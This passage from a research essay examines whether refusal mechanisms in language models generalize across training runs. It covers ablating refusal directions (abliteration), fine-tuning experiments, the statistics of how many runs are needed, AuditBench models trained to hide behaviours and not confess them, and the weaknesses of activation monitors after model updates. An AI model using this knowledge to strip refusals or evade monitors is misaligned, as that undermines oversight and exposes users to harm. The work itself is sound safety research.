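$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of $M$ is 1 if every row points the same way, and 16 if the rows have the same length and divide equally among 16 perpendicular directions.

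To apply this to a set of $N$ refusals, build a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its opening token and 0 everywhere else. If $c_k$ refusals open with token $k$, column $k$ contains $c_k$ ones. No two columns have a 1 in the same row, so the columns are perpendicular, and their lengths $\sqrt{c_k}$ are the singular values. The squared entries of $E$ add up to $N$, which gives Labunets's lemma:

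$$\mathrm{sr}(E)=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

For 80 refusals, the lemma gives the following values.

| Openings | Count of the most common opening | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 the same | 80 | 80/80 = 1 |
| 60 the same, 20 others | 60 | 80/60 ≈ 1.33 |
| 16 equally common openings | 5 | 80/5 = 16 |

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening. In the second set, the other 20 refusals could each have a different opening and the stable rank would still be 1.33. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset dominated by "I'm sorry" would therefore barely change the stable rank.

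### From the answers to the middle layers

The pushes on the activations can be much less varied than the answers, because they also depend on the model's predictions. Suppose the model is certain to open every reply with "Sure", and 80 example refusals are split equally among 16 other openings. The push for a refusal that opens with $r$ is $w_r-w_{\text{Sure}}$, so all 80 pushes include the same $-w_{\text{Sure}}$ term. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the pushes for $m$ equally common openings have a stable rank of $2m/(m+1)$. This is about 1.88 for 16 openings and stays below 2 however many openings there are.

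The stable rank can change again as the gradients propagate back to earlier layers. Labunets proves that if one invertible matrix $B$ mapped every prompt's gradient from the last layer to a middle layer, the stable rank could rise or fall by a factor of at most $\kappa(B)^2$. The condition number $\kappa(B)$ is the most that $B$ stretches any vector divided by the least. A condition number of 3 would allow a ninefold change. In a real transformer, this matrix differs between prompts because attention depends on the text, so this loose bound may not hold.

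Gradients also differ from the changes that training makes, because training adjusts the weights and moves activations only indirectly. For a small step size $\eta$, the change in the activation on prompt $i$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_i\approx-\eta\,J_iJ_i^{\top}g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the activation and the matrix $J_i$ records how the activation responds to each weight. Multiplying by $J_iJ_i^{\top}$ can turn the gradient and stretch some of its parts more than others.

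Labunets ran two experiments on the Instruct model to measure these effects, both using sets of 80 harmful prompts with 1 to 16 openings. The first kept the prompts fixed and assigned them different refusals. The second selected different prompts and kept the dataset's own answers. The table shows the stable rank at layer 7 divided by the stable rank at layer 15, the last layer.

| Measurement | Average ratio | Range |
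|---|---|---|
| Gradients, assigned refusals | 2.27 | 1.93 to 2.47 |
| Gradients, selected prompts | 2.16 | 1.67 to 2.99 |
| Actual activation changes, selected prompts | 0.83 | 0.70 to 1.09 |

The gradients became about twice as spread out by layer 7, while the actual changes became slightly more concentrated. Measuring only gradients would therefore overstate how much variety reaches the middle layers. The stable rank of the actual changes still rose as the openings became more varied, but it levelled off at 12 to 16 openings.

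In the second experiment, ablating one direction also had a somewhat smaller effect on prompts with more varied openings. But each set contained different prompts, so differences in topic could have caused the smaller effect. A controlled test has to keep the prompts fixed and retrain the model on different answers.

### Fine-tuning with 1 to 16 openings

Labunets ran such a test with 40 harmless chemistry prompts, which the Instruct model did not refuse. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using answers with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in roughly equal numbers. By the lemma, these sets of answers have stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 if the openings are split as evenly as possible. The last value is below 16 because 40 answers don't divide evenly among 16 openings, so at least one opening must appear three times.

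The copies learned at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Labunets then subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the activation on each refused-topic prompt. The stable rank of these differences rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Ablating a single direction, estimated at layer 8, also removed fewer refusals from the copies trained with more openings.

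Labunets followed two of the copies throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 points in the copy with 16. If these rates come from the 40 training prompts, the drops amount to 22 and 15 refusals. Each figure is also the largest of many measurements, which makes it sensitive to chance.

The result fits the prediction, but the evidence is preliminary. Labunets appears to have trained only one copy for each number of openings, so we can't tell whether the differences between conditions are larger than those between seeds. Labunets also estimated and ablated each direction on the same prompts, and used a loss that covered only the first token of each answer.

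The starting model had already been through the full OLMo 2 post-training sequence and could refuse. A copy trained on a familiar opening could reuse the existing refusal direction, while a copy trained on 16 openings would have to learn several openings the model rarely used. Either familiarity or variety could therefore explain the result. Training several single-opening copies, each with a different opening, would separate these explanations.

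The chemistry prompts are harmless, so a copy could learn to refuse them by recognizing their topic, without using whatever the original model uses to detect harm.

The checkpoints also match only on average refusal rate, so the copies may refuse different prompts. The effect of ablation changed quickly during training, peaking when refusals first became common and then declining. If varied openings take longer to learn, a copy trained on them could reach a 60% refusal rate at a different point on this curve. The two peaks suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation, but they come from only two copies.

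There is some support from other models. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on longer refusals that included explanations. After one direction was ablated, these models still refused over 90% of harmful questions, while the original models refused 14% to 21%. This comparison did not control for the extra training.

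### One mechanism spread out, or several mechanisms

If ablating one direction affects refusals less in one model than in another, that doesn't establish that the two models refuse by different mechanisms. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, found that even a weight edit designed to preserve a model's refusals can weaken the effect of ablation.

The fine-tuning result could arise from a shared mechanism. Suppose every refusal changes the activation by $c+s_r$, where $c$ represents a common decision to refuse and $s_r$ represents the choice of opening $r$. Suppose also that all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. With one opening, the changes have a stable rank of 1 and ablating their average removes them completely. With the same $c$ but 16 equally common openings, the stable rank is 1.88 and ablation removes only 53% of each change's squared length.

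If there is no common part and each opening has its own trigger, a refusal changes the activation by $s_r$ alone. With 16 openings, the stable rank would then be 16, and ablating the average would remove only about 6% of each change's squared length. The refusal rate of Labunets's 16-opening copy fell by up to 37.5 percentage points, which would be surprising if ablation affected every trigger so little. But refusals need not fall in proportion to the length removed, and many mixtures of the two cases are possible.

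I think the runs more likely share a common decision to refuse, with some variation added to it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to break activations in Gemma and Llama into features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger group was specific to certain styles or topics.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar pattern when they compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions a model can't answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, and the differences became more prominent in later layers. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason. But they varied the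 reason for refusing, so their results don't directly show how a model handles different openings.

The measured direction may instead mainly control the opening words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusing factual questions that it had answered wrongly. The steering could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing any activations, produced refusals at the same rate. If safety refusals work similarly, training on refusals that all open the same way would produce a direction that partly encodes that opening, and we would learn less about the decision to refuse by ablating it.

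A better experiment would follow the design proposed above for comparing SFT with DPO, but vary the openings instead of the training method. It would start from a model that has not learned to refuse. Some copies of that model would learn a single opening, with different openings for different copies. Others would learn all 16, assigned at random so that the opening carries no information about the topic.

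In the 16-opening copies, the experimenter would estimate a direction from prompts that the model refuses with eight of the openings. The experimenter would then ablate that direction on new prompts, including some that the model normally refuses with the other eight, and judge the whole reply. In the example with a common decision, ablation removes 56% of the squared length for the eight openings used to estimate the direction and 44% for the others. With separate triggers, it removes 12.5% for the first eight and nothing for the others. Similar effects on both groups would suggest one mechanism spread over more directions, while an effect only on the first group would suggest several mechanisms.

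The experimenter should also take the direction found in each single-opening copy and ablate it in the copies trained with other openings. All the copies start from the same model, so their coordinates should match closely enough to transfer the direction without realigning it. If ablating the transferred directions also reduces refusals, the wording has changed how the models express a refusal more than the mechanism that triggers it.

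## Deciding how far a finding from one run extends

Suppose an experimenter ablates one direction in one model and nearly all its refusals disappear. The finding could hold only for that checkpoint, for the recipe that produced it, or for refusal training in general. Supporting each wider claim requires repeating more of the training.

| Scope of the claim | What to repeat | What would defeat the claim |
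|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | The analysis, with new prompts and a second method | The effect disappears on new prompts, or a random direction has the same effect |
| One recipe on one base model | Post-training, with new seeds and data orders | A new run refuses the same prompts, but its refusals don't depend on the direction |
| One recipe across base models | Pretraining and post-training, with new seeds for both | The recipe produces a different mechanism on another base model, even after a correction for coordinates |
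| Refusal training in general | The whole comparison, with other training methods, example refusals and model families | A common method or dataset reliably produces a different mechanism |

Models from separate pretraining runs rarely refuse exactly the same prompts, so a claim about several base models should cover only prompts that all of them reliably refuse.

A single run with a different mechanism disproves a claim that every run shares the same one. Most claims, though, are about what a training recipe usually produces, and for those an exception only lowers the estimate of how often the mechanism appears.

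### How many runs are enough

Suppose a share $p$ of the runs that a recipe could produce have the mechanism. If the experimenter trains $n$ independent runs, the chance that all of them have it is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n}=0.05,\qquad p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

With any smaller share, $n$ successes out of $n$ would happen less than one time in twenty.

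| Runs, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on the share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A finding from a single run is compatible with a recipe that produces some other mechanism 19 times out of 20. If all 12 runs have the mechanism, the lower bound on how often the recipe produces it is 0.78, but one exception reduces that to 0.66.

Small samples can easily miss rare exceptions. The "harm" direction that Chang and colleagues measured was an exception in only four of 75 pretraining runs. A random sample of three of those runs would include none of the four exceptions about 85% of the time.

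The bound also assumes that the test for the mechanism never passes a model that lacks it. If the test wrongly passes a fifth of such models, the bound from five successes out of five falls from 0.55 to 0.44.

The runs must also be a fair sample of whatever the claim covers. Arditi and colleagues reported 13 successes out of 13 chat models, which would give a bound of 0.79 if the models were a random sample. But the models belong to five families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training. Counting each family once lowers the bound to 0.55.

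### Why twelve models can count as three

The twelve models that Chang and colleagues studied most closely come from only three base models. The four in which ablation at layer 11 had a weaker effect all share a base model, so the result is better described as a success on two base models out of three than on eight models out of twelve.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for grouped samples like this. If $n$ models come in groups of $m$, and models in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$ on whatever the experimenter measures, they carry about as much information as

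$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Twelve models in groups of four count as twelve if $\rho=0$ and as three if $\rho=1$.

Chang and colleagues' results give a rough value of $\rho$ for one measurement, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks. Across their 150 models, the pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance, the base model for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Among models that share a dataset, the base model therefore accounts for $32/(32+19)\approx0.63$ of the variance. With this value as $\rho$, the twelve models count as about four.

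Ignoring the grouping also makes error bars too narrow. In the twelve models, the correlation between differences in projection and differences in refusal was 0.362 at layer 11. Resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval from 0.339 to 0.382. Resampling the base models instead gave an interval from 0.267 to 0.494, about five times as wide. Even this wider interval is rough, since there were only three base models to resample.

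A nested design keeps these sources of variation apart. To compare SFT with DPO, for example, an experimenter could take five base models, post-train each one with both methods and use three seeds for every combination. That makes 30 post-trained models:

- Differences between seeds, with the same base model and method, measure chance in post-training.
- Differences between methods on one base model, averaged over seeds, measure the effect of the method there.
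- The spread of that effect over the five base models indicates how far it extends.

If, on all five base models, DPO concentrates refusal in one direction more than SFT does, the lower bound on the share of base models with this effect is 0.55. Treating all 30 models as independent would give a bound of 0.90, which is far too high.

Adding base models usually reduces error more than adding seeds. With the variances above, testing six post-training seeds on one base model reduces the error variance of a recipe's average rate by 31% compared with testing a single model. Testing two seeds on each of three base models reduces it by 73%, and testing one seed on each of six reduces it by 83%. These figures are rough because the researchers' intervals for the variance shares are wide.

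Repeating pretraining with different seeds is difficult because each run takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 A100 GPU hours. They avoided most of this compute by using base models that another group had already released with three seeds per dataset.

The relative effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds can also differ for other behaviours. In older suites of BERT models, a new fine-tuning seed reportedly changed task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. A small pilot can show which level varies most before the experimenter commits to a design.

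### How a diff from one run can fail in another

A diff can fail in a second run even when both runs refuse by the same mechanism. Between separate pretraining runs, the most likely cause is a change of coordinates, which the experimenter can check for by ablating a rotated direction, as described earlier. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by how it relates to activations on a shared set of anchor prompts. Rotation preserves the angles between activations, so a description based on those angles needs no realignment.

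The mechanism may also sit at another layer or token position. When Chang and colleagues measured each model at the layer and token position chosen by its own search, the correlation between differences in projection and differences in refusal fell from 0.36 to 0.10, probably because they were then comparing different tokens. A layer in one model can also have no direct counterpart in a model of another size. For example, a finding at layer 13 can't be checked at the same layer in Chang and colleagues' 150-million-parameter models, which have only 12 layers.

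Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found a similar pattern in attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. In nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the layer varied between seeds. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output. Even so, a claim about what a component does, or when it forms, may hold across runs even if its location differs.

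To check whether a finding extends to a second run, researchers can search every layer and position in that run, choosing the location on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Without separate test prompts, a location could appear to work by luck, because the search tries so many.

Redundancy can hide a component that matters. Suppose one run detects harm with a single attention head, while another has two heads that can each do the job. Ablating the head in the first run stops refusals, but ablating either head alone in the second changes nothing because the other still detects harm. Ablating both together would reveal the redundancy.

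A model can have several directions that each produce refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to create them. In three models trained this way, the researchers found four to six directions that each made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests when added to its activations.

Adding a direction is a different test from removing it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 0.5 stopped the model from answering at all, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. A diff based on one kind of intervention should include a separate prediction for the other.

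The hardest failure to detect is a direction that works without being the one the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when an experimenter patches a direction, which means copying an activation's component along it from one prompt to another. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$x'=x_B+\big(v^{\top}x_A-v^{\top}x_B\big)\,v$$

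Suppose part of a model's activation has two entries. The first is 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, though later layers would trigger a refusal if it reached 1. The model's real refusal mechanism is elsewhere. Now take $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and patch the component along $v$ from a harmful prompt, (2, 0), into a harmless one, (0, 0). The result is (1, 1), and the model refuses because the patch has turned a difference in the first entry, which never affects the output, into a change in the second, which is always 0 without the patch.

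Patching the two entries separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would have any effect. Nothing later in the model uses the first entry, and the second is 0 on both prompts. Cosine similarity wouldn't expose the mistake, because $v$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the real difference between the two activations.

A refusal direction computed as a difference of averages mostly avoids activating dormant circuits in its own model, since an entry that never varies contributes nothing to the difference. A direction taken from another run can include entries that never vary in the target model. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions that patching studies rarely state. The experimenter can split a transferred direction into the part along the target model's own refusal direction and the remainder, then test each. If the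 effect needs the remainder, the transfer is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Testing a prediction on a new run

All these checks leave the experimenter with choices, which can easily be adjusted until the diff appears to transfer. The best protection is to write down a prediction and then test it on a run that was not used to find the diff. The prediction should specify the location, the intervention, the expected change in refusals and a result that would count as failure.

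Chang and colleagues predicted that projections at layer 13 would explain differences in refusal better than those at layer 11. The prediction held on all 24 new datasets, which gives a lower bound of 0.88 on its success rate if we treat the datasets as independent. That assumption is generous, since several of the datasets are variants or mixtures of the same sources.

The strength of the relationship varied more. At layer 13, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 and reached the researchers' threshold of 0.5 in 21 of the 24 datasets. At layer 11, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.51, so researchers who studied only one dataset could have concluded that the direction there was irrelevant or fairly important, depending on which one they chose.

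### AuditBench and the effect of the training method

Few studies have tested interpretability tools on models that learned the same behaviour in different ways. The largest, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 hidden behaviours other than refusal, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The study trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of these behaviours, using either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe a fictional model behaving that way. It then trained each copy not to confess, using either SFT or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. Covering every combination took 56 models.

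An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent always had an ordinary chat interface, and in most tests one extra tool. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO.

Five of the tools read or changed the model's internals. The table shows their average effect on the agent's success rate, compared with chat alone.

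| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested these tools only on the first group would have concluded that they help. Each average covers 14 behaviours, so one unusual training run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

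Results from later tools show that a training method that makes models easier to audit with one tool doesn't necessarily do so with another. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large gains from a diffing method on models trained with documents, but results near the baseline on models trained with conversations. *WaXup* (2026), which uses a different technique on smaller Qwen versions of the models, had its largest gains on those trained with conversations.

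Some failures may also come from how a tool was built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty-steering tool with another and raised the discovery rate from 35–39% to 83–91%. The rate rose for both groups of document-trained models, including the KTO group, but the paper reported no results for models trained with conversations.

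The behaviours may also differ in strength between groups. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of the Qwen models trained with conversations and KTO, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. If the larger Llama models have the same problem, part of their low success rate is due to behaviours that were barely present. This is also a reason to match refusal profiles before comparing mechanisms.

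### Monitors built on one refusal direction

A monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's activations as it runs, for example to flag harmful requests. AuditBench suggests that a monitor built on one model's refusal direction needs testing on models trained in other ways before anyone relies on it for those models.

The analogy is weak for several reasons. AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown behaviour that the model was trained to hide, whereas refusal is open and the monitor's designer knows what to look for. The agent's success rates also depend on how well it used its tools. All the AuditBench models are narrow fine-tunes of models that were already post-trained, while refusal usually comes from training on a broad mix of data.

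More direct evidence comes from applying unchanged monitors to a model after further training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts in four base models, then applied them to two post-trained successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the classifiers' AUC (the chance of ranking a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the prompt set used for training. On a second prompt set, the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly detected alarming language.

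Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested monitors on two chat models before and after updates. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, compared with at most about 3% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Across all updates, AUC fell by that much in 35.9% of tests of monitors for harmful prompts, but in only 7.9% of tests of "refusal-compliance" monitors. However, the refusal-compliance monitors learned to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, so they tracked whether a model should refuse rather than whether it did. The 2,520 tests also come from just two models, so these percentages are less certain than the number of tests suggests.

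The damage was usually repairable. Duan fixed all 111 cases that needed repair by using unlabelled prompts to realign the updated activations with the original ones.

A refusal monitor will often still work after further training of the same model, but its owner should retest it after every change to the weights. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during later instruction tuning, most strongly in layers near the output. A monitor moved to a separately pretrained model would need retraining or a tested rotation between the two models' activation spaces.

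### When one checkpoint is enough

Many people who study a model's internals don't need their findings to generalize. A company that has deployed one checkpoint wants to know whether that checkpoint's refusals depend on a fragile direction. Training more models would help little with this, and the company would do better to spend the money on testing more prompts and using a second method of analysis. One model is also enough to show that a mechanism can exist.

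Trott considers a version of this objection, that interpretability studies individual models and doesn't look for general laws. Trott accepts that generalization would not matter if this were true, but replies that the field does aim for findings that hold across models. A related objection is that automated tools will soon make it easy to analyse every new model from scratch, which would remove much of the need to apply a diff from one run to another. Researchers would still need to know whether the tools work on differently trained models, and AuditBench gives reason to doubt that they do.

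Studying one checkpoint makes sense for audits and deployment decisions, as long as the claim is limited to that checkpoint. If a developer later fine-tunes the deployed model, the result is a new checkpoint that needs its own examination.

### A reporting checklist

Proposals for better reporting already exist. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind every causal claim and test at least one of them. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in ten interpretability papers or in a second set of 30, though their coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of the 30. Mahale proposes measuring what share of defensible analyses reach the same conclusion and requiring at least 80%. In Mahale's own study of GPT-2 small, 41% of analyses reached the most common conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for results in a form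 that other people's software can check.

For a claim about refusal, a report should include the following:

1. **Scope:** the checkpoint, recipe or wider group of models that the claim covers, and the standard for calling two mechanisms the same.
2. **Runs:** the number of pretraining runs, and of post-training runs on each. Every error bar should say whether it reflects new prompts, new seeds or new base models.
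3. **Behaviour:** refusal profiles for all the models, with the tolerance for calling them matched.
4. **Baseline:** how much the result varies when the experimenter repeats the analysis on one checkpoint, and how many reasonable methods agree.
5. **Assumptions:** what has to be true for the intervention to identify the mechanism, which of these assumptions the experimenter tested, and what remains of the claim if one is false.
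6. **Transfer:** the checks for coordinates, location, redundancy and unused pathways.
7. **Prediction:** what the experimenter predicted for a new run before analysing it, and the result, including any failures.
8. **Data:** the directions, components and results for each prompt, in files that others can use to recompute the figures.
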